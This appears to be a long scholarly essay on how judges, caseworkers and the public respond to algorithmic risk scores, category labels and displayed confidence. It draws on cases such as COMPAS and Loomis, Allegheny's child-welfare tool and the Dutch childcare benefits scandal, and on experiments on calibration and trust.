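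Suppose a lender finds that 12% of people who apply after midnight default on their loans, compared with 6% of other applicants. The correlation is real, and the software marks night-time applicants "high risk". Of every 1,000 people with that mark, 880 will repay. If the lender refuses them all, it turns away those 880. If it charges them all a higher rate, the rate may match the group's average risk, but the 880 who repay cover the losses from the 120 who default. Mittelstadt and colleagues gave a similar example, in which an insurer sets a premium for a group and every member has to pay it.

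Each applicant also belongs to many other groups. One of the night-time applicants might be a nurse who works late shifts, and nurses who apply at night might default only 4% of the time. Both figures can be correct. Whoever chose the category decided which figure the loan officer would see, and the words "high risk" give the officer no reason to look for the other. The label discourages "alternative exploration", which here means looking for facts that distinguish this applicant from the rest of the group.

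Drawing conclusions about a person from a population can be reasonable, as when doctors prescribe a drug because it worked in a trial. It becomes a mistake when someone treats the category as if it contained everything relevant about the person. Mittelstadt and colleagues gave good reasons to worry about this, but they reviewed arguments and did not test whether people who see a label stop looking for other facts.

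### Many possibilities and one value

In *Doubt and the Algorithm* (2019; accepted manuscript titled *Doubtful Algorithms*), Louise Amoore, a political geographer at Durham University, traced algorithmic certainty to the way a model produces its output. A neural network may contain hundreds of millions of weights, or adjustable settings, and a small change in them can change the result. Yet the network condenses all these possibilities into one value between 0 and 1, such as a risk score, and an agency acts on it. Amoore argued that this places the decision "beyond doubt".

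She did not mean that the people who build these systems feel certain. She interviewed designers of algorithms for border and immigration control, and one told her he "plays with" his neural networks. After training a model on past travel and immigration data, he took it to the border operations team in the next building to test its scores against the outputs they wanted. Designers like him kept adjusting the weights and checking whether the scores moved towards the target.

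Amoore compared this with advice from Ted Dunning and Ellen Friedman's guide to detecting unusual data. They told engineers to experiment with a model's sensitivity, and to weigh finding everything unusual against producing more alarms than anyone can respond to. At a border, the threshold for a flag may depend partly on how many travellers the staff have time to question. If staffing doubled, the agency might lower the threshold and flag travellers it had previously waved through, even though they had done nothing different. An officer who sees only the flag can't tell whether staffing levels influenced it.

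Amoore also argued that complaints about errors miss part of the problem. A system learns from "ground truth", a set of examples that people have usually labelled, and its score measures how closely a new case resembles them. A score that predicts a man will reoffend can be wrong and still correctly measure how closely his record resembles those of people who did. Engineers can also use the error to adjust the next version. Pointing out errors may therefore improve the model without making anyone less willing to act on its scores.

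Amoore (2020) developed the argument at book length in *Cloud Ethics*. *For cloud ethics*, an article that applies the book to hiring software, explains her phrase "double political foreclosure". First the model reduces many possible combinations of the data to one output, and then the institution uses that output to limit what can happen next. A rejected job applicant, for instance, never gets the chance to show that the score was wrong.

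Her historical example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986. NASA had put the chance of a failed mission at 1 in 100,000. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the disaster, asked people who had worked on different components to write their own estimates on slips of paper. The engineers responsible for the seals wrote 1 in 25, and those responsible for the engines wrote 1 in 200.

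NASA managers had taken comfort from 24 earlier flights without a mission failure. But if the true risk of failure were 1 in 25, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be 0.96 to the 24th power, or about 38%, so the record was consistent with the engineers' fears.

Amoore read the slips of paper as a demonstration that nobody could calculate the risk, and said Feynman's aim was not to correct NASA's figure. That is hard to accept, because an estimate of 1 in 25 is 4,000 times higher than NASA's 1 in 100,000, and anyone deciding whether to launch would have wanted to know that. The example better supports her point that a single official figure can hide serious disagreement among the people who know most. But those people were available, and Feynman uncovered their doubts by asking them.

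### Does a model have to give one answer?

Amoore wrote that the structure of these algorithms "dictates" a single final value. That is true of a network with one output for a yes-or-no question. But a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories uses the softmax function to compute a probability for each category, and a programmer decides whether the screen shows the top one or the top five.

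Even for a yes-or-no question, engineers can train the same model ten times from different random starting points and compare the results. Suppose the ten versions give a traveller scores from 0.35 to 0.80, with an average of 0.62, and the threshold for a flag is 0.60. The agency could use these same results to show its officers the word "flag", the average, the whole range or a message that the models disagree too much to be useful.

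Systems can also decline to answer. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow published a rule for when a recognition system should do so. If an error carries a loss of e and a refusal carries a loss of r, the system should refuse when the chance that its best answer is wrong exceeds r/e. If an error carries a loss of 100 and a refusal a loss of 5, it should answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. The same rule determines when a check is worth making, if the check catches every error.

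A program's single-value output is often a choice, and it may reflect what the customer wanted. In *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, Seaver cites Conway's Law, a piece of programmers' lore from the late 1960s, which holds that software takes the shape of the organisation that makes it. If four groups work on a compiler, a program that translates code, it will run in four passes. By the same logic, an agency whose staff either stop people or let them through is likely to get software that either flags a person or doesn't.

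Other critics of the time also treated outputs as something designers could change. *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?* (Crawford, 2016) draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who regards lasting conflict between incompatible views as a normal part of democracy. Crawford objected that ranking algorithms turn such conflicts into contests with clear winners, and suggested Mouffe's view as an ideal for engineers, which assumes that engineers have some choice about the output.

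Part of Amoore's argument still holds. An officer must eventually decide whether to stop a traveller, so someone has to reduce many possibilities to one. Showing a range leaves that step to the officer, who can then take the uncertainty into account. Researchers have since tested how people use several candidate answers instead of one. But a range or a list still comes from the same training data and categories. It can show that a model is uncertain between answers its designers allowed for, but not that they left one out.

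### What a human reviewer can still check

Governments often promise that a "human in the loop" will review what an algorithm recommends. Amoore called this person "an impossible figure", because nobody can meaningfully engage with all the doubts inside the calculation. She noted that when police use face recognition, the operator is supposed to decide whether to stop someone, but can't see the weights and thresholds that produced the match.

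She is right that an operator can't reconstruct the calculation, but checking an output doesn't require that. A pilot can test a fire warning by looking for other signs of fire without knowing how the warning circuit works. An officer can compare a face match with the person's documents, or ask questions that only the right person could answer.

An officer can check a claim about the present, such as who someone is, much more easily than a prediction. If a score predicts whether a traveller will overstay a visa, nothing at the desk can confirm it, and the officer may have little information beyond what the model used. This is close to the "impossible task" that Bainbridge described for plant operators who had to check a computer's decisions. Amoore's objection is therefore much stronger for risk scores than for identity checks.

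Her evidence about the people who use these scores is thin. The interviews she describes were with designers, and she does not report how border officers responded to the scores or how often they looked for other evidence. One of her own examples also counts against her argument. In it, an analyst who sees only risk scores on a screen still suspects that the model is "overfitting", which means that it has learned accidental features of its training data.

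*For cloud ethics* describes a similar case in hiring. In 2014, Amazon began developing software that scored job applicants on patterns in a decade of past applications, most of them from men. The software learned to mark women down. About a year into the project, the developers discovered this and questioned whether the software was valid, and Amazon eventually abandoned it. The developers could compare many scores and examine the training data, which a recruiter with one score on the screen could not have done. *For cloud ethics* also acknowledges that biased outputs matter only when employees find them convincing.

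"Beyond doubt" can mean that the people who use a score no longer doubt it, or that their doubts no longer affect what happens. Amoore seems mostly to have the second meaning in mind, since she writes that the decision is full of doubt and that the algorithm "decides with indifference". This is close to Porter's view. If following a score protects an official, a more honest display of uncertainty may lower the official's confidence without changing the decision. Field studies are needed to test whether real officials behave this way.

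None of this is unique to software. Officials assigned races under apartheid, and coders working on paper reduced a dying man's illnesses to one underlying cause. Software can apply a category to millions of people in a day, and those people may find no official who can explain it, which could make its categories harder to question than a clerk's. Software could also make errors easier to find, because an auditor can run the same program on thousands of cases and compare the results, which is difficult to do with a clerk. The critics gave reasons to worry about machine categories, but they did not compare how people respond to the same category from a machine and from a person.

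### When the right answer is not on the list

The researchers in the automation experiments could count errors because they knew the right answer, such as whether a gauge was in the red zone, and that answer was always among the options. Omission and commission errors are both departures from a correct response that the person could have given.

Many of the critics' cases have no correct answer. Ananny could not have determined by checking whether Grindr was truly "related" to a search for sex offenders, and the appeal boards in South Africa had no correct race to find. In such cases, a person can check every output carefully and still accept a bad question.

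The same can happen with a risk score. Suppose a border model learns from past refusals of entry. An officer could check each score against the traveller's file and correct every mistake in the score. An experiment that graded this diligent officer's answers against past decisions would record excellent performance. But if earlier officers had unfairly refused some nationalities, the scores and the experiment's standard would both contain that unfairness. To notice it, the officer would have to ask what the model had learned to predict.

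Experimenters could study this by giving people problems along with a machine's list of possible answers that omits the right one. They could count how many people propose an answer of their own, and compare them with people who receive the same list from a colleague and people who receive no list. They could also record what evidence each person opens, as Bahner and colleagues did with simulated faults. If people given the machine's list searched less and proposed fewer answers than those given the colleague's, that would support Ananny's claim about algorithmic categories in particular. If both groups did equally badly compared with people given no list, the problem would be receiving a list at all, whatever its source.

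## Risk scores in courts and public offices, 2016 to 2026

Judges and caseworkers who receive risk scores leave records of their decisions, so researchers can check how often those decisions followed the scores and what happened when the scores were wrong.

There is a good argument for giving officials these scores. The American psychologist Paul Meehl made it in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which collected about twenty studies in which professionals and simple formulas had predicted the same things, such as who would reoffend on parole. In all but one, the formula did as well as the professionals or better. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a parole officer may weigh an old conviction differently from one day to the next.

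William Grove and colleagues later confirmed the advantage but found it modest. Their 2000 review of 136 studies found formulas about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and professionals in 6% to 16%.

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But officials can mistake all sorts of details for equally good reasons to overrule a formula, and each unnecessary override brings back the inconsistency that the formula was meant to remove. On Meehl's argument, a good official overrides the formula when she knows something important that it doesn't take into account.

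Formulas may be only slightly better than people at predicting crime. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that many American courts use. But those people learned after each case whether they had been right, which judges seldom do. When Lin and colleagues (2020) withheld this feedback, people did worse than the formulas.

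### From a probability to a label

Officials usually see a number derived in several steps from the probability a model calculated. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes these steps at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate.

For each child in a report, one model estimates the probability that the authorities will place the child outside the home, and another estimates the probability that someone will call about the child again. The program ranks each probability and converts it to a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering a twentieth of the ranking. The worker sees one number, the highest score that either model gives any child in the report. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in",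 and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

The ranking omits the size of the risk. A score of 20 puts a child in the top 5%, but the worker can't tell whether children in that group have a 15% or a 60% chance of placement. Because the tool then reports only the highest score, the worker also can't tell which child it belongs to or which of the two outcomes it predicts.

It also gives large families more chances to get the label. Scores of 18 to 20 cover the top 15% of the ranking, so a single child has roughly a 15% chance of reaching them. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a chance of 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. Siblings share parents and family records, so the real increase is smaller.

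COMPAS reports show three bars, for the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new offence and of a violent offence. Each bar runs from 1 to 10 and ranks the defendant against a comparison group, so a 10 means the defendant is in the top tenth of that group, not that the outcome is certain. If violent reoffending is rare, most people in the top tenth for violence may still not commit a violent offence.

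Courts often see these scores in bands, with 1 to 4 called low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Suppose 48% of people who score 7 reoffend, compared with 52% of those who score 8 and 70% of those who score 10. An 8 is then much closer in risk to a 7 than to a 10, but the bands group it with the 10. Printing the bands in green, amber and red may make the difference between 7 and 8 look even larger.

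### The warnings in Loomis

The best-known ruling on such scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His COMPAS scores were high on all three risk scales. The trial judge told him the assessment identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The judge sentenced him to eleven years, six in confinement.

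Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores properly because the company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that he could check the facts used to produce them, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that other information showed the scores were wrong. It allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence.

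The court required every COMPAS report to carry a written warning to judges that the method is secret and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. The warning also states that some studies raised questions about bias against minority offenders, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not design it for sentencing. The opinion illustrates the point about groups with a young, unemployed man who was first arrested early in life and has failed under supervision. He will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence.

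The justices upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. He said he had used the scores to reinforce what the other factors suggested. His account may be sincere, but people are poor at reporting what influenced them, as the pilots showed when they remembered signs of fire that weren't there.

A judge who uses a COMPAS score to reinforce an earlier judgment can also count the same evidence twice, because the score depends largely on criminal history, which the judge had already considered. Suppose a judge starts with even odds that a man will reoffend, and a record like his is three times as common among people who reoffend as among people who don't. The record raises the odds to three to one, or 75%. If the judge then treats a high score based on the same record as new evidence of equal strength, the odds become nine to one,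 or 90%. A real COMPAS score contains some other information and may weigh the record better than the judge did, so it can justify some change, but not as much as an independent source would.

Chief Justice Patience Drake Roggensack agreed with the result but added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. An appeals court can hardly tell which a judge did if the judge lists enough other reasons. Judges must explain the sentence, but they can do so without checking whether the score is right.

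### How far a score moves people

Two online experiments tested whether COMPAS scores affected predictions by members of the public. In the first, 225 people read short descriptions of 40 real defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. A third saw only the descriptions, a third also saw the COMPAS scores, and the rest saw the scores with a one-sentence warning about possible racial bias, modelled on the one from Loomis. The three groups were right 54.2%, 51.0% and 53.5% of the time, and neither the scores nor the warning made a significant difference to accuracy.

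COMPAS was right in 65% of the cases, so people who copied it would have done much better than any of the groups. If anything, the participants used the scores too little or in the wrong cases. The result for the warning is hard to interpret because a measure of accuracy can't show whether people gave the scores less weight after reading the warning.

To measure influence more directly, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they lowered the real scores by up to three points for one group and raised them by up to three for another. Both groups then rated the same 40 defendants. The average rating was 3.88 in the group that saw lowered scores and 5.96 in the group that saw raised ones. The scores shown to the two groups differed by at most six points, so the difference in average ratings was at least a third as large as the difference in scores.

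A number can influence people's judgment even when they have no faith in it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In 2006 Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals throw loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Although the dice had no bearing on the case, those who threw a low number chose about five months on average, and those who threw a high one chose about eight. Some of a risk score's influence may therefore come from its being a number, and that part would remain if the score looked less certain.

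Participants in the second experiment were also not necessarily wrong to move towards the score. They had a few lines about each defendant and a score from a program made for the task, and they had no way of knowing that someone had altered the score, so a sensible person would have moved some way towards it.

From 2014, Poland's employment offices used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to 24 questions. The profile determined what help they could get. Staff could change it, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to official figures published in 2015 by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-liberties group. Panoptykon said staff rarely made changes because they lacked time, feared trouble with supervisors and believed the process was objective. Poland ended the system in 2019.

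Sorting people into three profiles from 24 answers is unlikely to be accurate enough to justify such a low override rate. If the program misplaced one person in ten, 10,000 cases would include 1,000 errors, and 58 overrides would leave at least 942 of them uncorrected. When staff depart from a score so rarely, the score is close to being the decision. The EU Court of Justice also made this argument about credit scores in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment.

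### Judges and call workers who went their own way

Other officials have resisted scores for years. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But judges also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways and appeared to use the scores less over time. The scores led to no detectable fall in reoffending or imprisonment.

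The departures followed a pattern. The program gave young people higher scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges continued to treat youth as a reason for leniency. They seem to have agreed that a 20-year-old was a high risk and still thought him less to blame than a man of 40. Such an override shows that the judge is also pursuing an aim the program doesn't measure, so it isn't evidence of whether the judge trusts the prediction.

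Kentucky had a similar experience with bail. A 2011 law required judges to consider a risk assessment, and Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly before judges gradually moved back towards their old habits. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded in a brief on the two states that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

The Allegheny hotline is a better test of scrutiny because some of its scores were wrong. After the county introduced its program in August 2016, a fault made some database searches return zeros, so the program calculated scores as if parts of a family's history didn't exist. Most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the scores the program should have shown and compared them with what the workers had done.

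The workers took the program into account. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. They followed the label less often when it was a mistake, investigating 66% of the cases that carried it on screen but 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

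Workers did better when the program understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the understated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. When a case should have carried the mandatory label but appeared with a placement score more than 12 points too low, workers investigated it about as often as cases that had the label.

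Workers could still hear the call and look up the family's records themselves, and they had learned to do the job without a score. Workers hired later might not have developed the same skills, which was Bainbridge's worry about plant operators. The result also does not mean that workers noticed the fault. They may have reached the right decision from the call and paid little attention to the number, which would explain how they handled individual errors so well yet worked with a broken program for months.

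The override rates from these offices differ enormously.

| Setting | What staff could reject | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Polish employment offices | A person's profile | 0.58% |
| Wisconsin corrections department | A COMPAS risk level | about 10% (the department's expectation) |
| Allegheny child-welfare hotline | A displayed "mandatory" label | 34% |

The jobs are too different to rank the staff by these rates. But Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval for each of these overrides, so a formal obstacle alone does not stop officials from disagreeing. Allegheny's workers also had independent evidence, while Polish staff mostly had the same answers that the program had scored.

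### Selective adherence and distrust of algorithms

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow advice from an algorithm more readily than the same advice from a person, as they should if algorithmic certainty makes people defer. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports their three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction about teachers from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

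The second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and people were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It happened with the expert's advice as well as the algorithm's.

The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not favour the algorithm over the expert either, but they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent national scandal over childcare benefits had made civil servants unusually alert to discrimination. That may be right, though a single survey can't separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between civil servants and the public. The experiments tested only whether people defer more to a machine than to an expert, so people might still rely too much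 on both.

Selective adherence is a serious problem when judging oversight by override rates. Suppose officials accept 95% of high-risk flags for one ethnic group and 75% for another with the same number of flags. The overall override rate is 15%, which looks like healthy scrutiny but hides the difference between the groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Alex Albright, who found that Kentucky judges overrode recommendations based on low and moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' overrides made racial disparities worse.

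Some people judge predictions more harshly when they believe an algorithm made them. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed 179 online workers the same ten loan applicants with predictions of whether each would repay. Half the participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and the other half read that a statistical model had. Four of the predictions wrongly said that an applicant would not repay. Participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst, by about a third of a standard deviation, and were less willing to see a bank use it.

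Participants rated the analyst and the model about equally until the first error, and only then did the ratings diverge. The difference was larger when all the errors were about women, so that a biased analyst got ratings similar to those of an unbiased model. Mok and colleagues told participants after every prediction whether it had been right. In a real office, a loan officer who refuses an applicant never finds out that she would have repaid, so he may not see the error that would make him suspicious. The experiment also recorded opinions, and a person can think a score is unfair and still act on it.

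### Field trials and the quality of overrides

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined whether American bail judges overrode risk scores in the right cases. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked.

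*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge deciding on bail received a risk assessment in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The assessments did not make the decisions on cash bail more accurate, but following the algorithm alone would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide.

*Better Together?* (2025), by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports a randomised trial with child-protection workers. Children had fewer hospital visits for injuries when workers had access to a risk score. The workers did not achieve this by investigating more high-scoring children. Notes of their discussions suggest that the score let them concentrate on other features of each report. This is close to the opposite of Ananny's claim that categories discourage alternative explorations, at least for teams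 that discuss each case and have other evidence.

Together, these trials weaken the case that officials generally stop thinking when they see a score, and the assumption that an override is a success. To improve decisions, a supervisor needs to know what information the official had that the program lacked, which a count of overrides doesn't show.

### Deference without belief

An official may also follow a score that he thinks is wrong. Suppose a clerk has six hours to see 24 clients, or 15 minutes each, and must spend 20 minutes writing a justification whenever he changes a client's profile. Three changes take an hour, in which he could have seen four clients. If his manager measures him by the number of clients he sees, he will change only the profiles that are glaringly wrong, even if he disagrees with others.

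A worker who fears blame will follow high scores but feel free to overrule low ones. If a child dies after a worker dropped the case, the death will be in the news and the file will show that the score was 19, while a family put through a needless investigation will probably never be in the news. The worker may also be acting in good conscience, since missing an abused child is terrible. Porter's officials also used numbers to protect themselves, but here only high numbers offer much protection.

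The pattern in Allegheny fits this explanation. Workers corrected scores that were too low across the whole range, but corrections of scores that were too high were clear only among the highest scores. The fault itself could also explain this pattern. It mostly replaced real entries with zeros, and a worker who opens the records can easily see a history that the program missed. A score that is too high is harder to notice when the records contain nothing unusual.

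Managers could test how much of the deference comes from the organisation by no longer requiring a randomly chosen half of the staff to justify overrides in writing, while leaving the scores unchanged. If overrides rose in that half, the paperwork had been suppressing disagreement. If they didn't, the staff may agree with the scores or have nothing to check them against. Poland's 0.58% override rate doesn't show which of these is true, and Panoptykon's explanation included both fear of supervisors and belief in the system.

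Strict rules can also move discretion to less visible places. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) applies the work of Michel Crozier, a French sociologist who studied a state-owned industrial monopoly. Rules covered nearly everything in its factories except machine breakdowns, which only the maintenance workers knew how to repair. Those workers gained a great deal of power because they decided how and when to make repairs.

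By analogy, a clerk who can't easily change a profile may still decide how to record an answer. If a man says he could work "some evenings", the clerk can enter him as available or unavailable, and may know which entry produces the better profile. The record would show full agreement with the program. An override rate near zero can therefore occur when clerks work around the program as well as when they defer to it.

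### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The scandal that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc mention involved an allowance for Dutch parents who use registered childcare, which the tax authority pays in advance and checks later. From 2013 the authority used a risk model to choose applications for its staff to review. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model counted non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that the reviewers got no explanation for an application's high score.

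The score thus unfairly influenced whom officials investigated. Reviewers could also infer from a high score that something was probably wrong, but not what it was. A reviewer in that position can't test the score and can only search the family's papers for a fault, so a high score leads reviewers to scrutinize the parents more without examining the model.

The ruinous debts came from policy. The authority read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received 10,000 euros and failed to prove that she had paid a few hundred euros of her own contribution could have to repay the full 10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Officials also judged many parents to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and therefore refused them an affordable repayment plan. Investigators stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare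 agency, which did not require a risk score. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the result an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

If the authority had picked files at random, the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined families, though without singling out foreign nationals. If it had reclaimed only the amounts in doubt, the biased model would still have subjected foreign nationals to extra checks, but few would have lost their homes or savings. More careful reviewers could have caught some misjudged cases, but they could not have helped a parent who had made a small mistake, because the rule still required her to repay the full benefit.

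### Scores that change the person scored

People react to their own scores, as officials do to the scores of others. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) tested what happens when people learn their own scores, with 566 participants playing borrowers in an investment game. An investor could keep 10 units of money or give them to the borrower. If the investor gave them away, the 10 units became 30, and the borrower decided how many to return. In the main condition, a machine-learning model used a questionnaire to predict whether each borrower would return more than 10 units, and the investor saw the prediction before deciding.

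Borrowers chose a repayment for each possible prediction before they learned which one was theirs, so Bauer and Gill could observe how the same person would respond to a right and a wrong score. With no prediction, borrowers returned 12.15 units on average. They returned 13.45 when the model predicted a generous repayment, and 9.13 when it predicted a poor one and the investor had handed over the money anyway.

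Nearly all of this came from wrong predictions. Borrowers whose questionnaires suggested they were inclined to reciprocate returned 13.73 units without a prediction and 9.49 when the model predicted they would not reciprocate. Less cooperative borrowers returned 9.41 units without a prediction and 12.46 when the model predicted they would reciprocate. Correct predictions made no significant difference. Sorting borrowers by questionnaire matched their actual repayments only 63% of the time, and each unit was worth ten cents, so the figures may not apply to defendants or job applicants.

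Bauer and Gill think the score worked partly as an anchor and partly as an excuse. A borrower who knows that the investor saw a bad prediction and invested anyway can tell himself that the investor expects little. Borrowers returned 9.13 units when they knew the investor had seen the bad prediction, and 10.45 when they knew the investor had not. Overridden predictions had this effect only when they came from an algorithm, not from human experts, which is one of the few results here that depend on the source being a machine. So an official who rightly overrides a bad score and tells the person about it may make that person more likely to behave as the score predicted.

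The model had predicted whether repayments would exceed 10 units. In both groups with wrong predictions, the average repayment crossed that threshold in the predicted direction. An auditor who compared the predictions with the repayments would count many of these errors as correct predictions. The auditor would need a group of borrowers who never saw their scores to detect the errors.

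## Experiments with displayed confidence, 2014 to 2026

Court files and hotline records show what officials did with the scores they received, but not what they would have done if the same advice had looked more or less certain. In an experiment, researchers can change only the confidence figure beside the advice and compare how people respond.

### Precise figures and stated ranges

A precise number can look certain even without a confidence score. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer showed in *Show Me the Numbers* (2014) that people treat precision as a sign of confidence. Someone who says a river is 1,213 kilometres long seems surer than someone who says 1,200. People tend to round when they are unsure, so this is a sensible inference about them, but it is a poor one about software, which prints as many digits as the programmer asked for. The risk calculator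 with records of only 13 patients could display 30.77%, even though its data fit a wide range of rates.

An obvious remedy is to print the range, but organisations may fear losing trust if they do. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. When a news item gave a range around a figure such as the number of unemployed, readers recognised that the figure was uncertain but trusted it and its source only slightly less. Stating the uncertainty in words reduced trust more. Fear of losing trust is therefore a weak reason to hide a range. However, the experiments measured what readers thought of the figures, and a person can notice a range and still act on the number in the middle.

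### How overconfident neural networks are

A confidence score is most likely to mislead people if it is too high. Chuan Guo and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that overconfidence was common in neural networks of the time. A small network of a 1998 design was about as confident as it was accurate, while deeper networks from the 2010s were more accurate but much too confident.

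Guo and colleagues used a measure called expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort the outputs into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the outputs. Suppose 600 outputs have an average confidence of 95% and 80% of them are right, while another 400 have an average confidence of 70% and 65% of them are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points. Guo and colleagues found an error of about 17 points for one deep network that sorted photographs into 100 categories.

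They also found a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides the network's internal values by a constant before softmax converts them to shares. Engineers choose the constant using cases with known answers. With a constant of 2, the network would label the cactus "cat, 63%" instead of "cat, 84%". The order of the categories stays the same, so the network gives the same answer with less confidence. Temperature scaling reduced the 17-point error to about 1 point.

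Matthias Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that some of the most accurate recent image classifiers were also among the best calibrated, so newer networks are not always more overconfident. But Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, still found large calibration errors in AI models that picked out puzzle pieces from a person's description. The models gave their choices an average probability of 97%, but only 53% of the choices were right. When the researchers asked separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, the calibration error fell from 44 points to 15. Calibration can therefore depend on how engineers extract the confidence score, as well as on the model and the task.

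### Changing the score

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After making a prediction, each worker chose between that answer and an AI model's. Half also saw a well-calibrated confidence score, stated as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Workers earned a small bonus for each right answer and lost money for each wrong one.

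When the model's confidence was above 80%, workers who saw the confidence score chose the model's answer more often than workers who didn't. Those who saw no score chose it about equally often at every level of confidence, so they apparently couldn't tell the model's stronger cases from its weaker ones. The scores had the same effect on workers who had to decide whether to use the model's answer without seeing it. These workers had no answer to evaluate, so the score itself was their reason to let the model decide.

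The workers' final answers were no more accurate with confidence scores than without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because the workers and the model were less accurate on the same cases. For example, the model might be right 95% of the time and people 85% of the time when the model's confidence is high, while both are right about 55% of the time when it is low. People would then usually agree with the model in the high-confidence cases even without seeing the scores. In the low-confidence cases, knowing to doubt the model would not help them, because their own judgement is no more accurate.

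Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of inaccurate confidence scores in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph from three choices. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

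| | Average confidence 60% | Average confidence 70% | Average confidence 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's actual accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of advice adopted | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| Gain in participants' accuracy, in points | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |

Changing the AI's average confidence by ten points changed adoption of its advice by 13 to 16 points, although the advice was equally good. People gained most from the AI when its confidence matched its accuracy. Among people shown inflated scores, the rate of wrongly following the AI rose from 28% to 41%.

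Only 11 of the 42 people who saw inflated confidence scores recognised that the AI was overconfident. In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on their practice answers. This time 31 of the 42 people in the overconfident group recognised the problem. They followed wrong advice less often but also rejected more good advice, so their overall results did not improve significantly. Learning that the scores were too high had also lowered their trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before.

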